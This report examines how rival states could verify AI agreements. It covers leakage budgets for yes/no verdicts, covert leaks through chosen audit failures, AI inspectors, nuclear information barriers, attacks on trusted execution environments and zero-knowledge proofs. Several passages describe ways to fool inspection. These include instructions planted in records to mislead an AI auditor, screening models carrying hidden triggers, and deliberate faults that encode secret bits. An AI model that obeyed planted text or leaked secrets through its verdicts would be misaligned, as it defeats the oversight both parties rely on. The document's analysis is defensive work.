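The machines could instead give one answer for a whole batch. Cankaya calculates that accurate checks on 3,000 randomly chosen records have a 95 percent chance of catching a violation that affects 0.1 percent of all records. A single "pass" or "fail" for all 3,000 gives the verifier this assurance and reveals at most 1 bit of information. But batches work only if false alarms are very rare. If one honest record in 1,000 failed by mistake, about 95 percent of honest batches would fail.

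An answer usually reveals less than the maximum, because the verifier can often predict it. Information theory measures the average with entropy, which is the sum of −p · log₂ p over all possible answers, where p is the probability of each. If the verifier expects a "pass" 99.9 percent of the time, the average is

0.999 × 0.0014 + 0.001 × 9.97 ≈ 0.011 bits.

A "pass" conveys about 0.0014 bits, and the rare "fail" conveys about 10. At the average rate across both answers, leaking 256 bits would take more than 22,000 answers.

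These low figures assume that the test looks for violations. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, describes how a dishonest verifier could abuse a system that answers yes-or-no questions about private files. The verifier could ask whether the first bit of a secret key is 1, then whether the second bit is, and so on. Both answers are equally likely each time, so every answer reveals a full bit. A verifier who writes the screening program for an evaluation environment could do the same by making the program return "fail" when a secret bit is 1 and "pass" when it is 0.

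Cryptographers have a formal model of this situation. In *Leakage-Resilient Cryptography from Minimal Assumptions*, the attacker may request the result of any function of the secret key, and may choose each function after seeing earlier results. The only restriction is on the total number of bits the attacker receives over the system's lifetime.

A leakage budget for an evaluation environment also has to cover repeated sessions. Rowstron allows about 40 questions per session, each with four possible answers, so a session can leak at most 80 bits. He concludes that a verifier could not reconstruct a 256-bit key, which is true after one session because 176 bits would still be unknown, but four sessions could reveal the whole key. The parties would therefore have to count every answer that could carry information about a secret for as long as that secret remains valuable. The prover can restart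 the count for a key by replacing the key, but it can't replace facts about its customers.

### Who approves the questions

A budget limits how much the verifier learns, but not what it learns. Since even one bit can be sensitive, the prover also needs some control over the questions. In Cankaya's design, the machines run a screening program only if both sides have signed it. Rowstron similarly suggests extending his system so that the prover would approve each question before the system answers it.

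Baker and colleagues point out that a prover who knows the tests can also work out the expected answer and check the content of the verifier's message as well as its length. In Cankaya's cross-check, the prover's own machine does this.

Approval protects the prover only if the prover understands what it is approving. Programmers can review a short keyword filter line by line, but if the screening program is an AI model, nobody can tell from its billions of weights how it will react to every record. A verifier that supplied the model could have trained it to respond to some hidden feature of the prover's data. Jointly choosing a publicly available model that neither party made would reduce this risk.

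The verifier, however, may not want to show its tests to a prover who could then design violations that pass them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the best approach may be to open some details of a verification system to public scrutiny and keep others confidential.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes how this conflict arose when outside evaluators tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Google wanted to protect the model's weights and code, and the evaluators wanted to keep their test questions secret so that no future model could train on them. Both sides loaded their material into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory and can prove which software it is running.

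In their method, each side may black out parts of its code. A program then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Nothing runs until both sides have approved it. The pilot fell short of this standard because the model depended on proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so some code was not inspected. The evaluators knowingly accepted this, but rival states probably would not.

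The approved list also leaves a gap, because a hidden program can use only harmless arithmetic to calculate one bit of a key and return it as the test result. If the parties allowed hidden tests in an evaluation environment, only the leakage budget would limit this leak.

Commitments make secret tests less necessary. Because the hashes prevent the prover from changing old records, the verifier can write a new test, show it to the prover and then apply it to those records. Seeing the test could help the prover hide only future violations, so the verifier would need to keep writing new tests. Secrecy still matters for the tests that decide whether a new model may go on the approved list, because a developer who knew the questions could train the model to answer them well.

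### Sending a message by failing

A machine can also leak information by making the comparison fail. Smart cards have the same underlying problem. *Checking before output may not be enough against fault-based cryptanalysis* (Yen and Joye, 2000) describes an attack that reveals bits of a card's key by disturbing its calculation and observing whether it still gives a correct answer. The attack works even if the card checks its result and withholds faulty answers, as some researchers had advised. Suppose the disturbance damages a number that the card uses only when a certain key bit is 1. If the card still gives a correct answer, that bit must be 0.

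In an evaluation environment, the verifier's machine can read the secret and leak it without any outside disturbance. To send a 1, it returns a wrong verdict. The prover's machine returns a different one, so no verdict leaves the environment, and the verifier reads the missing verdict as a 1.

Cankaya counts this as a leak of one bit per fault. He wants the parties to agree on a maximum fault rate and investigate any machine that exceeds it. But a single fault can leak more than one bit, because the machine can select which audit to spoil. If the environment issues one verdict a day, a single missing verdict could fall on any of 365 days in a year. Including the case where none is missing, there are 366 possibilities, which can encode about 8.5 bits.

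A fault budget should therefore take the number of audits into account. Suppose each of N audits ends in "pass", "fail" or no verdict, and the parties investigate once more than f of them have ended in anything except "pass". Until then, the number of possible histories is

Σ C(N, i) · 2ⁱ, for i from 0 to f,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i audits out of N. The base-2 logarithm of this sum is the most that the verifier can learn from the results. The table applies the formula to one verdict a day for a year.

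| Results other than "pass" allowed per year | Maximum leak per year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 bits |
| 4 | 33 bits |
| 10 | 73 bits |
| No limit | 579 bits |

A strict limit greatly reduces the leak, but only reliable machines can stay within it. If each of three machines failed by accident in 1 percent of audits, these failures alone would block about 11 verdicts a year. A dishonest machine could also use any allowance for accidents to fail deliberately.

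Retries can add to the leak. If a machine may fail up to three times before it returns the correct verdict, the delay can reveal how many times it failed, from zero to three, which is 2 bits of information. Releasing verdicts at fixed times would hide the delay, so the verifier would learn of a fault only if every attempt failed. However, the verifier needs to know about disagreements, because a prover can suppress a true "fail" by causing one. As a compromise, the environment could report the number of disagreements at long intervals without revealing which audits they affected.

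In *A comment on information leakage from robust code-based checkers detecting fault attacks*, Keren and Polian (2019) calculated how quickly such leaks add up in encryption hardware. In their example, nine extra bits protect a 64-bit key against tampering. Each time an attacker causes a fault, the checker's response reveals about 0.26 bits on average, and the fault has a 0.4 percent chance of going undetected. After 16 faults, the attacker would have learned about 4 bits, but the chance of escaping detection every time would be about 3 in 10³⁹. The device can respond to an alarm by changing its key, which makes the leaked bits useless.

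This result is only partly reassuring for an evaluation environment. The cross-check also detects a wrong verdict from a single machine, but it doesn't reveal whether the machine erred on purpose. Keren and Polian's attacker has to infer the key from the checker's reactions, whereas the verifier's machine can read the secret directly and choose the most useful bit to send.

### AI models as inspectors

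For tests that take judgement, an AI model may have to act as the inspector. Baker and colleagues compare AI auditors with human auditors and with tests fixed in advance. Fixed tests require their designers to foresee a wide range of cases. Human auditors can design new tests in response to what they find, but they remember the secrets they see. AI auditors might one day be able to do the same work, and the parties could erase the AI's memory afterwards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also considers AI review of sensitive information promising, but dependent on progress in AI capabilities and safety.

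Cankaya cites an early AI inspector by Hausenloy and Li, built on Anthropic's model Claude. It uses measurements such as power draw and temperature to judge whether hardware is training a model or running one. It returns a verdict, a confidence level and the signals that support its conclusion. An evaluation environment could not release that much detail, since a confidence level from 0 to 100 can alone carry more than 6 bits.

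Rowstron's system restricts its output much more tightly. The verifier's AI agent breaks a broad question into narrow ones and sends them to an AI auditor. The auditor can list, read and search the prover's files, up to a limit of, for example, 50 requests per question. A simple filter then lets through only "True", "False", "Unsure" or "Error". Even if the verifier tricked the auditor into writing out a secret, the filter would block the text.

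Rowstron tested the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. He asked five broad questions about each, two of which compared the code with the paper. The system concluded that the code fully implemented the paper in 18 cases, partly implemented it in two, and did not implement it in one. When he paired each codebase with a randomly chosen wrong paper, the system correctly answered "no" to both comparison questions in all 21 cases.

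The other three questions were about the code alone: whether it was complete and tested, how good it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. The wrong paper should not have affected these answers, but 18 of 63 changed. Rowstron considers most of these cases borderline. The verifier's agent may also have asked different narrow questions the second time.

Rowstron also checked the system's answers by giving another AI tool full access to the code. That tool disagreed with 11 of the 105 answers, all of them on the three questions about the code alone. In one case, the system had judged a program complete and tested, but the other tool found no working code in the program's source files.

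The audits took 20 to 85 minutes and required 23 to 54 narrow questions. Seven of the 21 audits used more than 40 questions, so they would not have fitted in one session with an 80-bit limit. The longest could have leaked up to 108 bits. A tight limit on leakage therefore restricts how thoroughly the verifier can investigate.

The experiments measured the quality of the inspection but did not test how well the system keeps secrets. Rowstron only simulated the protected hardware, and the auditor sent file contents to Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview over the internet. In an evaluation environment, the AI model would have to run on the machines behind the air gap. Rowstron also had the system audit its own code. It found that an early version lacked the limit on questions described in the draft paper, and it later rated the project's tests for information leaks as low quality.

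A cheating prover can also try to mislead an AI inspector by planting instructions in the records. The inspector has to read the original files, so Rowstron does not think a system can keep such text out without making the inspection less accurate. He relies on the evidence an attack leaves. Hashes commit the prover to all the files before the audit begins, and both the prover and the auditor sign a record of what the auditor read. The verifier can also ask the inspector whether the files contain planted instructions, but an inspector that has already been misled may answer wrongly.

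In Cankaya's design, the planted text also stays in the committed record, where a better inspector may find it later. Cankaya leaves open whether the advances in AI that make the monitored systems more capable will also make inspectors harder to fool.

### What happens after a "fail"

A bare "fail" for a batch of 3,000 records doesn't reveal which record failed, which rule it broke or whether the software made a mistake. The prover could dispute the result, and the verifier would have little evidence to show anyone else.

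Each stage of the investigation procedure that Cankaya proposes but has not specified would therefore reveal more than the last. Baker and colleagues describe options ranging from a single yes or no to unlimited intermediate results. One option in between is to point out the parts of the prover's declarations that need closer attention. The table shows how a procedure might work for a batch of 3,000 records and an agreement with eight rules.

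| Stage | What the verifier learns | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the batch passed | 1 bit |
| 2 | The first record that failed | 11.6 bits |
| 3 | Which rule it broke | 3 bits |
| 4 | An excerpt of 1,000 characters | 8,000 bits |

The first three stages reveal less than 16 bits in total, but the fourth reveals hundreds of times as much. Baker and colleagues mention that, before the fourth stage, human auditors could volunteer to stay physically isolated while they examine more detailed results.

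The environment could also preserve evidence without releasing it. Rowstron's system writes a detailed log of the auditor's reasoning and encrypts it so that only the prover can read it. In a legal dispute, the prover could decrypt the log to support its case, and the signed hashes would show that nobody had altered it. Rowstron gives the verifier an encrypted copy, but Cankaya's design would have to keep the log on site. A guilty prover would have no reason to decrypt the log, so the agreement would have to specify what happens if it refuses.

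Staged disclosure also gives a dishonest verifier a reason to cause false alarms. It could write a screening program that flags harmless but valuable records, to try to reach the stage where it receives excerpts. The parties could limit how many times a year an audit may reach this stage. Inspectors from the third party could also read the record first and release an excerpt only if they confirm the problem. The prover would then have to trust the third party with some of its secrets, but a false alarm would no longer reveal them to its rival.

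## Information barriers in nuclear inspections

Nuclear arms inspectors similarly need a short verdict on an object whose design must stay secret. A warhead gives off gamma rays, and its gamma spectrum, the number of rays at each energy, depends on the materials inside, their amounts and their arrangement. Inspectors could use the spectrum to tell a real warhead from a dummy, but the same data would help them work out the design. They have long wanted a device, called an information barrier, that keeps the spectrum inside and shows only a pass or fail.

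The host, who owns the warhead, is in the prover's position, and the inspector is in the verifier's. The host needs certification, or assurance that the instrument can't leak the secret even when it malfunctions. The inspector needs authentication, or assurance that the displayed result comes from a genuine measurement. In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), Alexander Glaser explains that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can make the machine show a green light on demand. Inspectors could look for such a trick by taking the machine apart after the measurement, but by then it has handled the secret and could reveal it.

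### CIVET: a computer simple enough to inspect

In *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology*, Sastre (1988) imagined an inspector who sees everything, sends out a single bit and then forgets the visit. He proposed using a computer in this role.

Sastre reasoned that if the host cheats and the inspectors find out a few days later, the harm is probably limited, but leaking a weapon design does immediate and permanent harm. He therefore proposed that the host control the machine before the measurement, to check it for hidden transmitters, and that the inspectors take it home afterwards, to check it for tampering. This is safe only if the machine retains no measurement data, so he ruled out every component that stores data without power. He also fixed the length of the measurement so that its timing would reveal nothing.

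Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States built a prototype in the early 1990s. *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) describes it as having a gamma-ray detector, a custom circuit board with a simple processor, and no operating system. All its memory was on four removable cards. One card held the program, and another, which the inspector supplied, held a check code for every instruction. If an instruction did not match its code, the machine stopped. The host and the inspector could each compile the program and compare the results byte by byte. They could also check the chips by destructively examining a random sample from a large batch.

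US exercises used CIVET on warheads and warhead components (Zuhoski, Indusi and Vanier, 1999, *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification*). CIVET was also one of three systems demonstrated at Pantex, the US plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons. Different types of weapon were clearly distinguishable there, but individual weapons were very difficult to identify (Tewell, 2014, *Template Measurement Approach*).

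These exercises tested the measurement, while a Russian team led by the All-Russian Research Institute of Automatics examined whether a rival could trust the device. The team praised the simple hardware and detailed documentation, but the software relied on Microsoft compilers and a commercial library with no available description. The team also warned that memory chips could be disguised as capacitors, and that software could give a false result when it detected a radioactive label on the object.

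### TRIS: comparing 17 numbers

The Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) compares a warhead with a template, a stored measurement of an item that both sides accept as genuine. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes the version that Sandia National Laboratories built.

1. The device measures the background radiation and calibrates its energy scale with a small thorium source.
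2. It measures the item and reduces the spectrum to 17 broad energy groups.
3. It compares these 17 numbers with the template, after checking the template's digital signature.
4. It calculates a reduced chi-square, which is roughly the average squared difference divided by the variation expected between honest measurements. A value below 4 is a pass, so the typical difference may be up to about twice the expected size.

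A "red" processor handles the secret data, and a "black" processor runs the keypad and display. A steel plate separates them, and they communicate by light through pinholes. Once secret data is present, they exchange only whole-number codes that stand for stored messages. This design should prevent any single failure from releasing the spectrum.

The host supplies the equipment, so the inspector needs ways to check it. The inspector enters a number, and the device uses it to compute a hash of its own firmware. An identical device with known firmware should give the same hash for the same number. Because the inspector can choose a new number each time, the host can't prepare the answer in advance. But a hidden chip could store a clean copy of the firmware and hash that copy while the processor runs something else. A scanner can recognise the enclosure by the crystal pattern in its welds and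 detect holes in it, though this doesn't reveal what was inside when the host welded it shut.

Sandia had good evidence that the measurement worked. An earlier device without a barrier had been checking plutonium weapon cores at Pantex since 1994, and another demonstrated template matching in 1997. The weaknesses were in the electronics. In *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System*, Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2010) point out that the first TRIS had its spectrum analyser outside the protected enclosure, and that its firmware check did not cover the data in one programmable chip. Sandia has since developed two more generations. The newest, described in *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)*, keeps the two-processor design and is intended to make certification and authentication easier.

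The United States once certified an information barrier for use on a classified object in front of Russian visitors. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) reports that the visitors had no way to authenticate it, and that nobody had yet authenticated any information barrier. Padilla, Siefert and colleagues likewise say the central problem is the difficulty of developing a barrier that inspectors can authenticate.

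### Old chips, punched cards and circuits without software

Kütt and Glaser tried to solve the problem with a chip from the 1970s. Their device, IBX II, runs on an Apple IIe computer, whose 6502 processor has only 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have mapped the processor's whole circuit, and its designers are very unlikely to have planted a backdoor for an inspection device conceived decades later. The IBX II program is about 4,000 bytes long. It reduces a spectrum to 12 numbers and compares them with a template in two to three minutes.

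The inspectors would still have to confirm that the chip is an old 6502 and not a modern imitation. Kütt and Glaser suggest X-ray microscopy or a test of the chip's age, but leave both to future work.

Glaser and colleagues then replaced the electronic template with a punched card. The device displays a hash of the card, so inspectors can check on every visit that the host is using the same one. Of the card's 512 bits, 288 hold the template and 208 are padding chosen by the host, which prevents inspectors from finding the template by hashing likely values. A mask laid over the card can reveal selected holes if the host later agrees to disclose more. In 100 measurements of a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball, the device accepted the ball every time. This shows that false alarms are rare under steady conditions, but the experiment included no false items.

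*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes an information barrier that uses no software. Its circuit has about 500 parts, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to test individually. The circuit counts neutrons that have passed through an object. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons of certain energies, and slower neutrons reach the detector later, so a neutron's arrival time reveals its energy. The circuit counts only during two agreed time windows, one where uranium-235 absorbs strongly and one where it doesn't. The ratio of the two counts depends on how much uranium-235 is in the beam. A uranium foil of secret thickness hides the amount in the object from the inspectors.

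Only 15 of the parts handle the raw signal, so the host knows where to look for leaks. However, Kowitt and colleagues have not defined a procedure for certifying the parts, and their analysis does not cover the detector, the cables or the neutron source. Their main result uses data from only the two days when the source was stable.

### Measurements that never record the secret

Hamel (2019) points out in *Physical Encryption of Sensitive Gamma-Ray Templates* that any system that captures a spectrum risks leaking it, even behind an information barrier. Physical zero-knowledge methods avoid recording the secret. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested one that uses gel-filled tubes where neutrons produce visible bubbles.

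Before the inspection, the host privately exposes each tube to neutrons. Suppose a genuine warhead would let through enough neutrons to make 700 bubbles in a certain tube. The host preloads that tube with 500, so the total after the inspection is 1,200, which is what the beam would produce with nothing in its way. A dummy produces different totals, but a genuine warhead leaves about 1,200 bubbles in every tube, so the inspector learns nothing about its design.

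A host could cheat by preloading the tubes to match a dummy. To prevent this, the host prepares n sets of tubes for n objects, one of which is a trusted reference, and the inspector assigns the sets at random. If all the other objects are dummies with matching tubes, the host escapes detection with a probability of at most

1/n + β(1 − 1/n),

where β is the largest chance that a mismatched object and set pass the test. With n = 10 and β = 0.1, this is 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19. Repeating the test reduces it further. A cheating host also risks exposing its own secrets, because mismatched tubes can reveal features of the objects.

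The table shows how well the newer devices told genuine items from false ones.

| Device | Genuine item | False item | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBX II | Cobalt-60 source | Same source with weak caesium-137 added | Clearly separate scores in 150 measurements of each |
| Analogue circuit | Highly enriched uranium | Depleted uranium | Ratios of 0.372 and 0.482, six standard errors apart |
| Bubble detectors | Pattern of steel and aluminium cubes | Four altered patterns | Three clearly rejected; the fourth differed less (p = 0.013) |

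All these items were simple stand-ins for warheads, and no experiment included a hostile party that tried to defeat the equipment.

Small outputs can add up to a large leak here too, which is the risk a leakage budget has to limit. In a method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, each measurement gives only one number, the share of X-rays that gets through the object. Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026), in *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, simulated 1,030 such measurements with 1 percent noise and reconstructed the layers of simple spheres from them. They assumed a symmetrical object with a known centre and left out the foil that normally disguises the values, so they did not break the full method.

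### Which lessons carry over to AI

Simple circuits are useful mainly for small parts of an evaluation environment, such as the network taps and the instructor. Even if a 1-megahertz chip like the 6502 could do one AI calculation per cycle, it would need about 32 years to match one second of work by a modern accelerator. Just reading a 70-gigabyte model at one byte per cycle would take it 19 hours. Kowitt and colleagues' circuit also has to be physically reconfigured to change what it measures, whereas an evaluation environment has to accept new programs.

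Nuclear researchers have failed to build a single machine that both sides trust, and redundancy removes the need for one. But it requires the prover to let a machine that the verifier trusts read its secrets, as in Cankaya's design. Seager and colleagues ruled this out when they designed TRIS. They considered protecting the host's secrets more important than convincing the inspector, and concluded that the host must supply the equipment. In Cankaya's design, the air gap and the filtered output therefore have to provide the protection that a nuclear host gets from supplying the device.

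Sastre's exchange of custody fits this arrangement poorly, because a large AI machine might still hold secrets when the verifier takes it home. Random selection is more promising. Kowitt and colleagues describe a procedure in which the inspector supplies n copies of an instrument and the host examines all but two, destroying them in the process. They put the chance of an undetected substitution at 2/[n(n − 1)], or about 2 percent for ten copies. That figure assumes that cheating requires both remaining copies to be altered. If one altered copy is enough, the chance that it escapes examination is 2/n, or 20 percent for ten copies. The method would suit a cheap instrument better than AI racks, since destroying eight of ten racks at $4 million each would cost $32 million, and the examination could still miss a trojan in a chip.

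AI verification has the advantage that replayed inference can match the original in every bit. Every nuclear test needs a tolerance, which a good fake might exploit, because radiation counts vary randomly and warheads of the same type differ slightly. Tewell notes that finding out how strict the comparison can be would require testing many more items. An AI verifier can also sample from millions of records and re-examine old ones with better software, whereas a dismantled warhead cannot be tested again.

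*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no known major failures in the strongest verification systems for nuclear treaties, which relied on methods such as satellites, seismic sensors, material accounting and site visits. These systems were used for easier tasks than examining secret records. The US and Russia counted missiles and bombers under their treaties, but Kowitt and colleagues note that no state has yet tried to verify warhead dismantlement under an agreement with another state. The successful treaties are therefore better evidence that inspectors could count AI chips and inspect data centres than that they could examine secret records.

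Baker also observes that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. States could similarly start an evaluation environment on less sensitive workloads, which would give them experience with false alarms before their most valuable secrets were at risk. They would need that experience because nuclear research offers no ready-made procedure for disputed results. Tewell lists the wrongful rejection of a genuine warhead among the open challenges.

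## Trusted execution environments and zero-knowledge proofs as alternatives

Cankaya's design needs three machines because rival states have no single machine that both trust. Two other approaches would avoid the duplication. Cloud companies already sell trusted execution environments (TEEs), which should let parties who distrust each other share one computer. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, could let the prover show that it computed a result correctly without exposing the secrets to anyone else's machine.

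### How a trusted execution environment works

On an ordinary rented server, a program called the hypervisor divides one physical computer into several virtual machines and can read the memory of each. A trusted execution environment (TEE) uses the processor to block this access. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) describe AMD's version in *AMD SEV-SNP*. A small security processor on the chip creates a separate encryption key for each virtual machine and never gives it to the hypervisor. The chip encrypts data when writing it to memory and decrypts it when reading it back, so the hypervisor can read only encrypted data. The chip also checks memory accesses against a protected table, to stop the hypervisor from swapping one encrypted block for another.

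A user also needs to know which program will receive the data, and remote attestation provides this information. Trask and colleagues describe a form of it with five steps.

1. As the virtual machine starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it. It also creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private.
2. The user sends a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
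3. The chip signs a report containing the hashes, the public key and the random number. The signing key derives from secrets that the manufacturer burned into that chip.
4. The user checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. To find the expected hashes, the user or someone it trusts builds the software from its public source code.
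5. If everything matches, the user opens an encrypted connection tied to the public key and sends its data.

With an AMD trusted execution environment, the user no longer has to trust the hypervisor or the cloud company's administrators, but relies heavily on AMD. Its chips must contain no backdoor, its firmware must have no exploitable flaw, and its root keys must stay secret. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) points out that anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can sign a valid report about any software without having the chip.

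Asad and colleagues add that users must trust whoever houses the hardware not to attack it physically. Users must also examine the program, because attestation identifies the program without showing that it is safe.

### Two trials with AI models

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses TEEs to test a model when its developer wants to hide the weights and the auditor wants to hide the questions. Both send encrypted material to the TEE, which runs the test and signs a statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to the score. The statement goes into a public log. When a member of the public later uses the model in another TEE, that TEE can show it is running the audited version.

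Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on Amazon's TEE, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. This TEE could not use a graphics chip and had little memory, so the team compressed the weights to 4 bits. The compressed model scored 51.4 percent on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed version on a graphics chip. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on the graphics chip. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the TEE, $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores and $0.12 on the graphics chip. The team expects an overhead of about five times with graphics chips that support TEEs.

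They also suggest running an audit on several makes of TEE, so each party can choose which signature to trust. This makes a false result harder to pass off, but the secrets leak if any one TEE is broken. Cankaya's three clusters involve the same trade-off.

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the double-blind evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Two outside organisations tested the model. AVERI, an institute for AI verification and evaluation, used prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

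The parties submitted and approved code through software from the non-profit OpenMined. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the replies. Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute had run an earlier trial in 2024 using only public material: the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset.

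The 2026 pilot showed that organisations will entrust real secrets to this method. Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the pilot provides no evidence about how safe the model is. They report that the method added less than 5 percent to the computation, and that the main obstacles were legal agreements and code review. The pilot used a single NVIDIA H100 chip. Larger models need linked chips, which they leave to future work.

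In the pilot, Google owned the model and the cloud service, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders could not fully reproduce the operating system because each build requires private signing keys. A TEE should protect users unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude, but here the evaluators also had to trust Google's part in the checking. That may be acceptable between organisations with contracts and reputations to protect, but a state is unlikely to let a rival verify the rival's own machine.

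### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have repeatedly broken the protections of trusted execution environments (TEEs). SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail, an attack from October 2025 that requires physical access, works against the latest TEEs from Intel and AMD. It also defeats the attestation of NVIDIA's graphics chips, which depends on those TEEs.

In September 2026, researchers from three universities and Google disclosed another physical attack, described in SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. The attacker must already control the server's software, and needs brief physical access and a circuit board costing less than $200. On one of Intel's TEEs, the researchers took full control of protected virtual machines and could forge attestation. The attack had a more limited effect on AMD's technology. No simple software update can fix the weakness.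 Intel and AMD responded to both attacks by saying their products are not meant to withstand physical access.

Some attacks need only software. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes one from April 2026 that let a malicious cloud company read protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports. AMD has issued firmware updates.

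Side channels remain even when the encryption is unbroken, because a hypervisor can observe when and where a program uses memory. Chip makers leave much of this problem to software developers. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a covert channel that carried 497 kilobits per second out of a protected virtual machine, fast enough to leak a 256-bit key in about half a millisecond. The attacker in this experiment could supply a program to run on the protected data, much as a verifier supplies a screening program.

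Attestation also doesn't show where a machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to a connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine. This matters less in an evaluation environment, where inspectors can see which machine a fibre leads to.

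### Why states need more protection than companies

A cloud company that secretly opened its customers' servers would risk its business, and it can use cameras and locked cages to deter its own staff. The prover in an international agreement, however, controls the building and the guards, and may have leverage over chip makers. Gloria Z thinks keys are relatively easy to extract physically in this setting, and that it is probably unacceptable for a state to rely only on chip makers based in the other state. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so China would have particular reason to object.

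With a stolen or forged attestation key, the prover could sign a false "compliant" verdict, or the verifier could pass off a machine it controls as a genuine TEE and persuade the prover to send its secrets there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warned in 2024 that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against well-resourced states, and the later attacks support that warning.

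### The case for using them anyway

Gloria Z still favours TEEs, mainly because they are already on sale and companies have commercial reasons to improve them. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have designed systems that use TEEs to process AI requests without seeing users' data. A user's app checks the attestation before it sends anything, and a treaty inspector could make the same check without reading any conversations. Gloria Z expects years of attempted attacks to expose the flaws for engineers to fix. She also hopes open chip designs, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, will make hardware easier to inspect.

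She concedes that companies gain little by defending against hostile states. Attesting one virtual machine also reveals nothing about another on the same server. In her example, an operator of 10,000 chips diverts 1 percent of their capacity to secret work. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, the secret work would take about 100 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, a limit in a treaty proposed by MIRI. Verifiers would therefore still need to combine TEEs with network taps or other measurements of the whole data centre.

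Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) cites a report by the research organisation RAND that strongly recommends trusted execution environments (TEEs), when available, for model weights that must be safe from state-backed thieves, provided the TEEs include protection against physical attacks.

An evaluation environment could use TEEs as an extra layer of protection behind the air gap. Data that escaped from protected memory would still have to get out of the enclosure, and guards would make physical attacks harder. A forged attestation alone would not release a false verdict, because the other parties' machines would return a different one. A TEE also destroys its memory key when it shuts down, which leaves only encrypted data in the memory chips. This would help protect the prover when broken parts are replaced, provided the prover trusts the processor.

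### Proving a result without showing the data

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. For an AI model, the statement might be "I know weights with hash H, and running them on the input with hash X gives the output with hash Y." Proving it takes four steps.

1. The parties agree on a program and translate it into a long list of equations, called a circuit, that only a correct calculation satisfies.
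2. The prover runs the program on its own machines and records the values that solve the equations.
3. It uses these values to create a short proof.
4. The verifier checks the proof against the hashes and the circuit, on its own computer at home.

With a zero-knowledge proof, a false statement has a negligible chance of passing. The verifier needs no machine in the prover's building, so no verifier equipment can leak plaintext. The prover could run a screening test on the challenged records and prove that it returned "compliant". The verifier would learn only that verdict, which the prover could not forge.

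The prover has to see the screening program to run it, so this kind of zero-knowledge proof hides the prover's data but not the verifier's tests. The double-blind evaluation hid both. Planted text could still mislead an AI inspector, and the proof would correctly show that the inspector had returned "compliant".

### Speed, rounding and faulty circuits

Creating a proof takes far more computation than running the model. An early system called ZKML needed about an hour for a version of GPT-2 with 81 million parameters. In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds on one graphics chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) still listed zkLLM as the fastest system. It also cites VeriLoRA (2026), which takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of a light form of fine-tuning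 on a 13-billion-parameter model. A verifier could reduce the burden by demanding proofs for only a random sample of records.

Proof systems use exact whole-number arithmetic, while AI chips round after each operation. Earlier systems avoided this mismatch by converting the model to fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. With two digits, 0.004 becomes 0, whereas a chip's floating-point format would keep it. The proof then covers a slightly different calculation from the one the chip performed.

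Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this difference for inference but not for training. Between rival states, it could be a problem for inference too, because the verifier would have to allow a tolerance that exact replay does not need.

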